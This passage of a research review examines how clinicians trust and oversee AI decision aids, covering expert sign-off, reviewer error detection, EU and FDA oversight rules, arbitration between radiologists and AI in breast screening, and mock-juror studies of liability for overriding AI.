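| Catches 20% of errors | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *r* the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects:

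share of approved outputs that are wrong = *e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

Expert approval lowers the error rate only if the reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones. If 10% of outputs were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 5% of all outputs at random would look selective, but 10% of the approved outputs would still be wrong.

Clinicians would struggle to tell the good reviewer from the poor one. The poor reviewer approves more outputs (93.5%, compared with 87.5%), so a hospital that took a high approval rate as a sign of quality would prefer the poor reviewer. Clinicians would also be slow to learn the difference from experience, because even with the poor reviewer, a clinician has about a one in six chance of seeing 20 approved outputs in a row without an error.

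Better reviewing would not fix the problem with the last step of the argument. A good reviewer gives a clinician reason to trust the approved outputs, but the tool itself still errs in 10% of cases. If the reviewer works only during the day, a doctor who has grown used to an error rate of 2.3% will face one of 10% at night. She would then trust the tool too much, because her trust was based on a check that doesn't happen at night.

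### Whether reviewers check independently

A reviewer usually sees the tool's answer before forming her own judgement, which exposes her to the same automation bias as any other clinician. A hospital could have reviewers record their own findings first, but each approval would then take as long as a full second reading.

Even ordinary checking can cancel out the time a draft saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant their usual standard, and changed only about 8% of the content. Yet good drafts did not save them time, because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify everything. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox". The pilot was very small, but the problem is probably common. A hospital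 that expects sign-off to be much faster than unaided work may be asking reviewers to check less.

Independent checking also requires something to compare the output with. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a consultation. Scribes are not decision aids, but their users rely on the same safeguard, a clinician who signs every note. Two of the three commercial products produced notes of telephone consultations that described physical examinations, which could not have taken place. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, and the note still described the rash under physical examination. The clinician who took the call could recognise this as false, but a supervisor who had only the note might not.

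### How many errors reviewers catch

Experts can catch most errors when their task is to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues planted common mistakes in 200 radiology reports, including omissions, spelling errors and confusion between left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of them, and attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%. GPT-4 found 82.7% and took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 seconds for the fastest human reader.

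A wrong diagnosis can be much harder to spot than a wrong word. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. A reviewer would also have to recognise that the suggestion was wrong, although these radiologists were not reviewing another reader's work. If a reviewer caught 45.5% of the tool's errors in the example above, about 6% of approved outputs would still be wrong. Both figures in the example are therefore realistic, 80% for proofreading and 20% for a difficult judgement by someone with little experience.

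Evidence from clinical notes suggests that reviewers can catch errors that appear in the text. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Simulations suggest that omissions are harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. A clinician with only a minute between patients would probably miss omissions first.

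The more often a tool errs, the more errors get past even a good reviewer. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes and had AI models look for errors in the 565 notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which a connected patient record might have prevented. If a reviewer caught 80% of the faulty notes and rejected 5% of the sound ones, almost 9% of the approved notes would still contain a failure, about the same as for the easily swayed reviewer of a tool that errs in 10% of cases. The notes were unsigned drafts, so the study does not show how many of these failures clinicians would have caught.

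Approval also depends on the standard a reviewer applies. Fox and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions, which told it to dismiss an error if it reasonably could, and 79.0% under lenient ones. A physician on the research team then looked at nine possible errors that the strict process had rated important but dismissed, and judged all nine to be real failures. Human reviewers may vary less than an AI given opposite instructions, but a signature alone doesn't show whether the reviewer looked for every missing detail or only for mistakes that could injure the patient.

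### When an AI corrects an expert

In two experiments at Colorado State University, an AI checked a human expert, the reverse of expert sign-off. The participants were members of the public who watched as clients or patients, not clinicians. In both experiments, they trusted the expert less after an error, but their trust in the AI that helped correct it did not change significantly.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 157 online participants played students choosing courses with an academic adviser. For some of them, the adviser did not notice that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI to check, or received an automatic correction from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

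Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Advisers with no AI averaged 63.9 after a mistake and 84.6 without one. Advisers who asked the AI to check averaged 67.3 after a mistake and 83.3 without one. How the AI entered the process did not significantly affect trust in the adviser, the AI or the two together. The researchers suggest that a correction shows people both that the process can recover from an error and that the adviser needed correcting.

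Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then repeated the design in a medical setting. They asked 166 online participants to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, and showed them a video of a technician at work. The technician made two errors or none, and always finished with a satisfactory scan. Participants rated the technician's trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and those who had seen an AI also rated the AI's.

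| Who checked the scan | Technician, after errors | Technician, no errors | AI, after the technician's errors | AI, no errors to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician, with a reference book | 5.00 | 5.52 | | |
| AI, when the technician asked | 5.19 | 5.37 | 5.11 | 4.67 |
| AI, automatically | 5.54 | 6.18 | 5.36 | 5.14 |

In the combined data from both experiments, errors significantly lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, including perceived expertise, general trust and willingness to use the expert again, but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. In the ultrasound study, ratings of the AI were slightly higher when the AI had caught errors. Trust in the AI and trust in the expert therefore did not rise and fall together, although the researchers did not directly test whether the effect on the expert was larger than the effect on the AI.

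Automatic checking made the technician look more competent. Participants rated the technician's expertise 5.7 out of 7 when the AI checked automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked the AI for help and 4.6 when the technician had only the reference book. In a few comments, participants said asking for help suggested inexperience, while others saw it as careful work. The advising study found no such difference, so the advantage may be specific to medicine, or to this video.

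If clinicians reacted the same way to a specialist correcting an AI, each correction they saw would lower their trust in the AI, even though it prevented harm, and might not raise their trust in the specialist. But clinicians know more than these participants and would have many more cases to learn from, so they could react differently. The AI was always correct, and participants saw only one short interaction. Neither experiment shows what happens when the checker approves an error, which is the main risk of sign-off.

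Mertz and colleagues include a German study in which patients with prostate cancer trusted AI more when a physician controlled it. A hospital could have good reason to tell patients that a doctor reviews the AI's output, but the finding does not show that the review restores the doctor's own trust.

### Local validation and clinical champions

Clinicians say expert approval matters to them. In the studies that Mertz and colleagues reviewed, trust in a Swedish melanoma aid for primary care depended partly on its accuracy, its certification and recommendations from dermatologists. Obstetric staff in the Netherlands also named validation, along with explanations and good personal experience of a tool. American ear, nose and throat physicians valued AI that agreed with their own judgement and with expert analysis.

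A dermatologist's recommendation could be useful to a general practitioner who lacks the training to judge the tool's output. The tool's agreement with the practitioner's own judgement is less reliable evidence, because the tool can also confirm a mistaken judgement. These studies asked clinicians about trust in general or about a tool they might use. They did not compare clinicians who received an expert endorsement after an error with clinicians who received none.

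Acute-care clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* stressed their authority to override a tool. In the accompanying survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable and accurate insights. One nurse said, "I still go through the reasoning myself". Clinicians like her may still want a chance to check the answer themselves, even after someone else has approved it.

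Local validation could help most when clinicians overreact to an error. Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust collapsed after an error even though the tool was still performing within expected bounds. Suppose a hospital tells its radiologists to expect the software to miss about one cancer in ten. A single miss then gives them little new information, and the hospital can check whether recent misses exceed that rate. Without such a figure, the radiologists can't tell an expected failure from a sign that the software has gotten worse.

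A hospital's decision to adopt a tool is not evidence that anyone has validated it, as the Epic Sepsis Model showed. Approval can also go out of date when the software is updated or the hospital's mix of patients changes.

Some field evidence suggests that local changes to a tool affect how much clinicians use it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in a large New York health system, whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. From October 2023 to August 2024, they used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved, particularly among physicians. This was a change to the tool rather than an expert's approval of it, and other changes over the same months could also have contributed. The software also drafted replies to the roughly 80% of messages that staff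 never answered, which gave them more to review.

No field study appears to have isolated how a clinical champion, a local validation or a specialist's review affects clinicians' trust after an AI error. A hospital could test this by introducing specialist review at some sites before others, then comparing clinicians' ratings of the tool and their responses to its right and wrong advice. Measuring trust alone would not be enough, because an endorsement could raise trust and also lead clinicians to accept more errors. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with more positive attitudes to AI consistently accepted more of its recommendations, but that clinicians often could not tell which ones were correct. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, a false announcement of an update restored trust.

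### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act and American guidance on decision support both focus on whether a person is able to judge the tool's output, and neither treats a signature as sufficient.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

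These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those for emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

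A radiologist's signature on an AI's report could record that she used her power to accept or reject it, but not that she understood the software's limits, had time to look at the scan or felt free to disagree. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the EU AI Act requires two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical AI.

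In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The guidance is not binding and addresses the companies that make the software, not the clinicians who use it.

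The FDA advises these companies to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed. The agency considers that clinicians probably won't have time to review a recommendation independently when a decision is urgent. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, however carefully a radiologist checks the result.

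A pharmacist who approves a recommended dose after seeing the patient's kidney function, the guideline and the calculation has done the kind of review that the American exemption is meant for. But the signature in the patient's record would look the same if the pharmacist had seen only the recommended dose. To find out whether its reviewers are really overseeing a tool, a hospital would need to know what information they see and how long they have for each case. It could also add past cases with known errors to their work and count how many of the errors they catch.

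## When clinician and tool disagree

A clinician who disagrees with a decision aid can override it, defer to it, adopt part of its advice, gather more evidence or pass the case to someone else. Overriding the tool is right in a false conflict, but it can harm the patient when the tool's warning is correct. The clinician can't tell at the time which situation she is in. Few experiments have deliberately created such disagreements. Fike and colleagues found that this was rare even among the six studies they chose for their review of trust and reliance under risk.

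### Following part of the advice

Most experiments on diagnosis let clinicians either keep their answer or switch to the tool's. Advice on treatment has several parts, such as the drug, the dose and the timing, and a clinician can follow one part without the others. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied this with 24 intensive care clinicians from an American hospital system. Each thought aloud while deciding on treatment from the records of four real patients with sepsis. They decided one case without AI, and for the other three they saw the AI's recommendations on intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

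The researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Followed some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

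One clinician in the "negotiate" group agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give fluids as well. Another chose to start with fluids and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. These clinicians were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable. The AI still had no influence on half of their 36 decisions.

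Clinicians chose the same combination of treatments as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't. Their agreement with the usual choice of senior physicians fell from 63% without the advice to 50% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the advice departed from the usual choice in 36 decisions but fully matched the AI in only six of them, so counting only full agreement would miss most of these departures. The advice may have moved some clinicians away from standard treatment without leading them to adopt the AI's full plan.

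A compromise is not necessarily safer than either plan. The model's developers estimated its benefit from past patients whose treatment resembled its recommendations. That estimate provides little evidence about a plan that combines the model's advice on fluids with a clinician's choice of vasopressor. The researchers also could not judge which decisions were right, because experts disagree about how to treat sepsis and nobody can know how a patient would have fared on another treatment. They picked moments when the AI departed from common practice, so the study does not show how often clinicians negotiate in ordinary work.

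Explanations of the AI's advice made clinicians rate it as more useful but did not make them agree with it more often. Many wanted different information instead. Eleven of the 24 said they would examine the patient next, for example with an ultrasound scan. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would "walk into the room, do a leg raise" to see whether more fluid would help.

New evidence can settle a disagreement better than another look at the AI's reasons, because neither the clinician nor the AI has used it yet. A radiologist, for example, can compare a scan with an earlier one or order a more detailed one. But a new test takes time, which a patient with falling blood pressure may not have, and its result can also be wrong.

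### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening has a formal procedure for disagreement. In the UK's national programme it works as follows:

1. Two readers examine a woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests.
2. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.
3. The arbitrators review the mammograms, the readers' opinions and any earlier mammograms, and make the final decision.

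Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with an AI from Google. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases.

One of the centres arbitrates only disagreements, so its arbitration rate shows how often readers disagree. Two human readers disagreed on 3.9% of women, and a human reader and the AI disagreed on 9.4%. At the other centre, which arbitrates every proposed recall, the arbitration rate rose from 11.3% to 13.8% with AI.

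When the AI recommended recalling a woman who did not have cancer, arbitrators overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women whose cancers were found at the original screening (13), between screening rounds (28) or at the next round (52).

Although 93 is small compared with 2,307, far fewer women had cancer than did not. Of the 371 women whose cancer was found after the original screening, the AI had flagged about 105, and arbitrators overruled it for 80, or about 76%. They rejected its correct warnings about these cancers at about the same rate as its false alarms.

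Arbitrators often had a reason to reject a correct warning. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 overruled cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. About three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. The arbitrators used these earlier images, unlike the AI, and may have dismissed a suspicious area because it had not changed.

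The study's percentages can be used to compare arbitration with a simpler rule of recalling every woman whom either the reader or the AI flags for recall.

| Rule | Women with cancer recalled (of 723) | Women without cancer recalled (of 44,879) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader or AI can recall | 473 | about 5,300 |
| Reader and AI, with arbitration | 356 | about 1,440 |
| Two human readers, with arbitration | 347 | about 1,570 |

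*The 723 women include those whose cancer came to light up to 39 months after screening.*

With AI as the second reader, arbitration spared about 3,860 women an unnecessary recall but also prevented the recall of 117 women with cancer, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Some of the 117 might have gone undiagnosed even if recalled, because their tumours were still too small to find or the AI had marked the wrong place.

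With arbitration, one human reader plus AI was no worse than two human readers, within the margin the researchers had set. They estimated that total reading time would fall by about 40%, even with 53% more arbitrations. But arbitration largely removed the AI's main advantage over a second human reader, which was detecting cancers earlier.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found a similar shift in workload, with 46.4% fewer screening reads and 60.3% more arbitration reads. It also identified 40 cancers that two human readers had detected but a reader and the AI missed. A centre that arbitrates only disagreements or proposed recalls would not review such cases again, because the reader and the AI agreed.

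### Disagreement in a working screening service

The London study used old mammograms, so its decisions affected no patients. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested a different AI in a working service in Aberdeen. The AI read the mammograms of 10,889 women, and human readers completed their usual double reading without seeing its results. When the AI recommended a recall and the human readers had not, other readers reviewed the case.

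There were 1,345 such cases, or 12.4% of the women. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found from 106 to 117. Reviewers rejected the AI's recommendation in 96% of these disagreements, and about one disagreement in 122 led to a cancer diagnosis. Arbitrators had already reviewed four of the 11 cancer cases and decided against a recall.

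In just over half of the cases they rejected, reviewers saw no notable change from an earlier mammogram. In another 30%, the area the AI had marked looked benign. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. Reviewers recalled 0.8% of the women in these reviews, compared with 16.7% in reviews that took one to two minutes. Reviewers probably spent longer on images that already looked suspicious, so this difference doesn't prove that longer reviews would find more cancers. It is too early to know how many of the rejected warnings were correct, because the women's three-year follow-up is not complete.

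The 96% figure covers only the cases the reviewers saw, in which the AI recommended a recall and the human readers did not. The AI could not cancel a recall that the readers had chosen. A hospital that also let the AI overrule proposed recalls would need separate evidence on how often it wrongly dismissed a cancer.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study from Strasbourg by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, found that radiologists scrutinised an AI's opinion more closely than a colleague's. Four radiologists made the final decision on mammograms from 220 women after seeing marks by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first opinions were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Most of this difference came from radiologists removing the AI's false alarms.

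The clinicians rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. They also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers. The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's more frequent false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

This result differs from Gaube and colleagues' experiment, in which labelling the same advice as human or AI did not significantly change physicians' diagnoses. In Strasbourg, the AI and the radiologists each made their own errors, so the second readers could recognise mistakes typical of software. They corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI. Labelling the source may therefore help most when clinicians know how that source tends to fail. But the study had only four second readers, and nearly four in ten of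 the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

### Keeping the AI's opinion on file

A radiologist may decide differently if a later reader of the patient's file could see that she overruled the AI. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the pilot study of lung cancer detection, tested this by asking radiologists to decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They were told either that the hospital would keep the AI's results in the patient's file or that it would delete them. In one version, the AI also drew a box around any area it flagged as suspicious.

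| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results increased the rate of missed cancers at least sevenfold in every version. Keeping the results seemed to make radiologists follow wrong advice somewhat more often, but the difference was statistically significant only for false alarms. Even that difference was small, at 5.5 percentage points, or about two of 40 readings (five radiologists each read eight cases with a false alarm from the AI). For missed cancers, there were only 20 readings in each condition.

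The boxes were associated with fewer missed cancers, even though no box appeared on the scans that the AI wrongly called normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on other scans saved radiologists effort, leaving more attention for scans without boxes. But the radiologists always saw the version with boxes last, after they had read the same images three times, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

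The researchers think radiologists followed the AI's results more often when they were recorded because agreeing then seems legally safer. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be stronger in practice. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already keep the AI's findings permanently on stored images. If a hospital records the AI's opinion but not the radiologist's reasons for rejecting it, a lawyer could later portray a well-reasoned override as careless.

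Deleting the AI's opinion would avoid this, but the hospital could no longer check whether its radiologists were rejecting too many correct warnings, and a patient harmed by an error could not find out what the software had reported. The pilot study shows that record-keeping may affect decisions, but it is too small to settle which records hospitals should keep.

### How mock jurors judge an override

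Experiments with mock jurors support the concern that overruling an AI increases a radiologist's legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, which was published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein, who also led the pilot study, led the experiment. Participants judged a radiologist being sued for missing a patient's abnormality.

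Bettelheim (2026) reports in an Axios news article, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that participants in two cases were more likely to rule against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if the AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in a case where a missed brain bleed caused irreversible brain damage, and 78.7% did so in a case where a patient died after the radiologist missed lung cancer.

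Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A juror who hears only that the software found the cancer may think that any careful doctor would have followed it. If the juror also hears that 1,334 of 1,345 similar warnings in the Aberdeen figures did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, rejecting one may look more reasonable. But the error rate doesn't measure the quality of the radiologist's decision, and a warning about an obvious tumour still deserves attention even if most warnings are false.

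A second experiment tested whether the way a radiologist works with the AI affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. In it, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

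The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading did not help the patient. Jurors apparently gave the radiologist credit for the extra care, though more than half still found a breach when the scan was read twice. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read scans twice, but they would need other evidence that the second reading catches more errors.

AJMC (2026), the news site of a managed care journal, cautions that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts. The experiment also does not show whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bettelheim reports that courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology. In a real trial, expert witnesses could explain how hard the abnormality was to see.

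### Why liability favours following the tool

These findings give radiologists a reason to follow an AI's alarms even when they doubt them. Following a false alarm usually harms the patient less than rejecting a correct one, and a rejected alarm may also become evidence against the radiologist. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries this will lead to more defensive medicine.

If the Aberdeen reviewers had deferred to the AI and recalled every woman it flagged, the recall rate would have risen from about 4.5% to nearly 17%. They might have found more than 11 additional cancers, but well over a thousand more women would have had further tests. Legal pressure to follow alarms could therefore increase relative AI reliance but reduce relative self-reliance.

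The pressure is weaker when the AI reports nothing abnormal. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the AI also missed can point to the AI's agreement, and the mock jurors were less likely to rule against such a radiologist than against one who missed something the AI had flagged. Fear of blame may therefore make radiologists careful about what the AI flags without making them search harder when it flags nothing.

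People also consistently see physicians as more liable than AI companies, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins University researchers cited by Bettelheim. Radiologists are divided on who should be responsible. In a European survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

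In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Liability protection could make clinicians more willing to override a tool they think is wrong. But if it covered every case involving AI, clinicians would have less legal reason to check a tool's advice before following it.

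### Recording the reasons for an override

Clinicians who fear blame might leave overrides out of the record, but writing down their reasons could protect them better. For example, a radiologist might write that the marked area is an old surgical scar that has not changed in three years. If the case went to court, that note would show that she had considered the warning and had medical grounds for rejecting it. The jurors' response to a second reading suggests that evidence of care matters, although neither juror experiment tested a written explanation.

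Clinicians' reasons for overriding the tool also help a hospital improve it. The Aberdeen reviewers rejected most warnings because the flagged area had not changed since an earlier mammogram or looked benign. A developer could have the AI compare new mammograms with old ones. If the hospital also knew which patients later developed cancer, it could identify the reasons that most often accompanied mistaken overrides.

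However, the way a hospital asks for reasons can influence decisions. If clinicians must write an explanation to override the tool but can accept its advice with one click, following it is easier, especially on a busy day. A hospital could ask for a short reason in both cases, or have clinicians record their own finding before they see the AI's. It could also limit the requirement to serious warnings, since a long form for every false alarm would encourage people to enter the same phrase.

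Fike and colleagues suggest testing structured prompts that ask users to reconsider when they disagree with an AI. Such a prompt might ask a radiologist what she can see that the AI could have missed, and what would change her mind. The second question could help her recognise a correct warning. The researchers recommend measuring whether the prompts change decisions, since a clinician might find a prompt reassuring but still make the same mistakes.

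### When patients learn of the disagreement

Telling patients about a disagreement can make them doubt the doctor. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. They could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant, which agreed or disagreed with the doctor's recommendation of cognitive behavioural therapy.

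Participants found the recommendation more credible when the doctor and the tool agreed. Disagreement made them see more medical uncertainty and rate the doctor as lazier. These effects appeared only among participants who found the doctor humanlike, and disagreement raised uncertainty most among those who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The study used a brief chat about everyday stress, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other care, such as a cancer diagnosis.

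The researchers suggest explaining why the AI might disagree. For example, a doctor could say that the AI learned mostly from white Western patients and may be less accurate for someone from another background. They also suggest a softer approach, which is to say that a tool has highlighted points worth exploring. This may cause less alarm, but a patient choosing between treatments may need to be told plainly that the doctor and the AI recommend different ones.

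### Comparing rules for resolving disagreement

A hospital can decide in advance who prevails when a clinician and a tool disagree. Each rule handles false conflicts and correct warnings differently.

| Rule | False conflict: clinician right, tool wrong | Correct warning: tool right, clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician decides | The patient is safe if the clinician keeps her answer | The patient benefits only if the clinician changes her mind |
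| The tool decides | The tool's error always reaches the patient | The patient always benefits from the warning |
| Act if either reports disease | A false alarm leads to needless tests, but a false all-clear does no harm | The patient always benefits from the warning |
| A third person decides | The third person can stop the error but may be misled too | The third person can rescue the warning or dismiss it |
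| A further test decides | A good test supports the clinician, at the cost of time and money | A good test supports the warning if it can detect the problem |
| Combine parts of both plans | The patient may receive part of the bad advice | The patient may miss part of the good advice |

Acting whenever either reports disease is suited to situations where missing the disease is much worse than a needless test. Suppose a hospital considers a missed cancer 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall, and a recall would prevent the whole of that harm. If *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, recalling the patient is worthwhile when:

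50*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1 ÷ 51 ≈ 2%

In Aberdeen, about 0.8% of the AI's additional warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, which is below this threshold. Among women whom a reviewer agreed to recall, the figure was 20%, well above it. By this calculation, reviewing the warnings was better than recalling every woman the AI flagged. The share of correct warnings could be higher than 0.8%, because some of the women whom reviewers did not recall may have had cancer. A hospital that weighed the harms differently would have a different threshold.

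The same rule doesn't work for many treatment decisions. If an AI recommends a vasopressor and a clinician wants to give fluids, giving both is not automatically the cautious choice, since each has risks. If the patient can wait, gathering more evidence at the bedside is more useful. If not, the hospital needs to have decided beforehand who is responsible for the decision, so that the disagreement does not delay treatment.

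Arbitration works best when the third person brings new information or makes different mistakes from the first two. In the London study, arbitrators rejected most of the AI's false alarms but also most of its correct warnings about cancers that were found later. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence scores, clearer explanations and feedback on patients' eventual diagnoses might help arbitrators tell correct warnings from false alarms. They also raise the possibility of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. Fewer correct warnings might then be dismissed, but only if the AI's high-confidence warnings are usually right, which a hospital would first have to check on its own patients.
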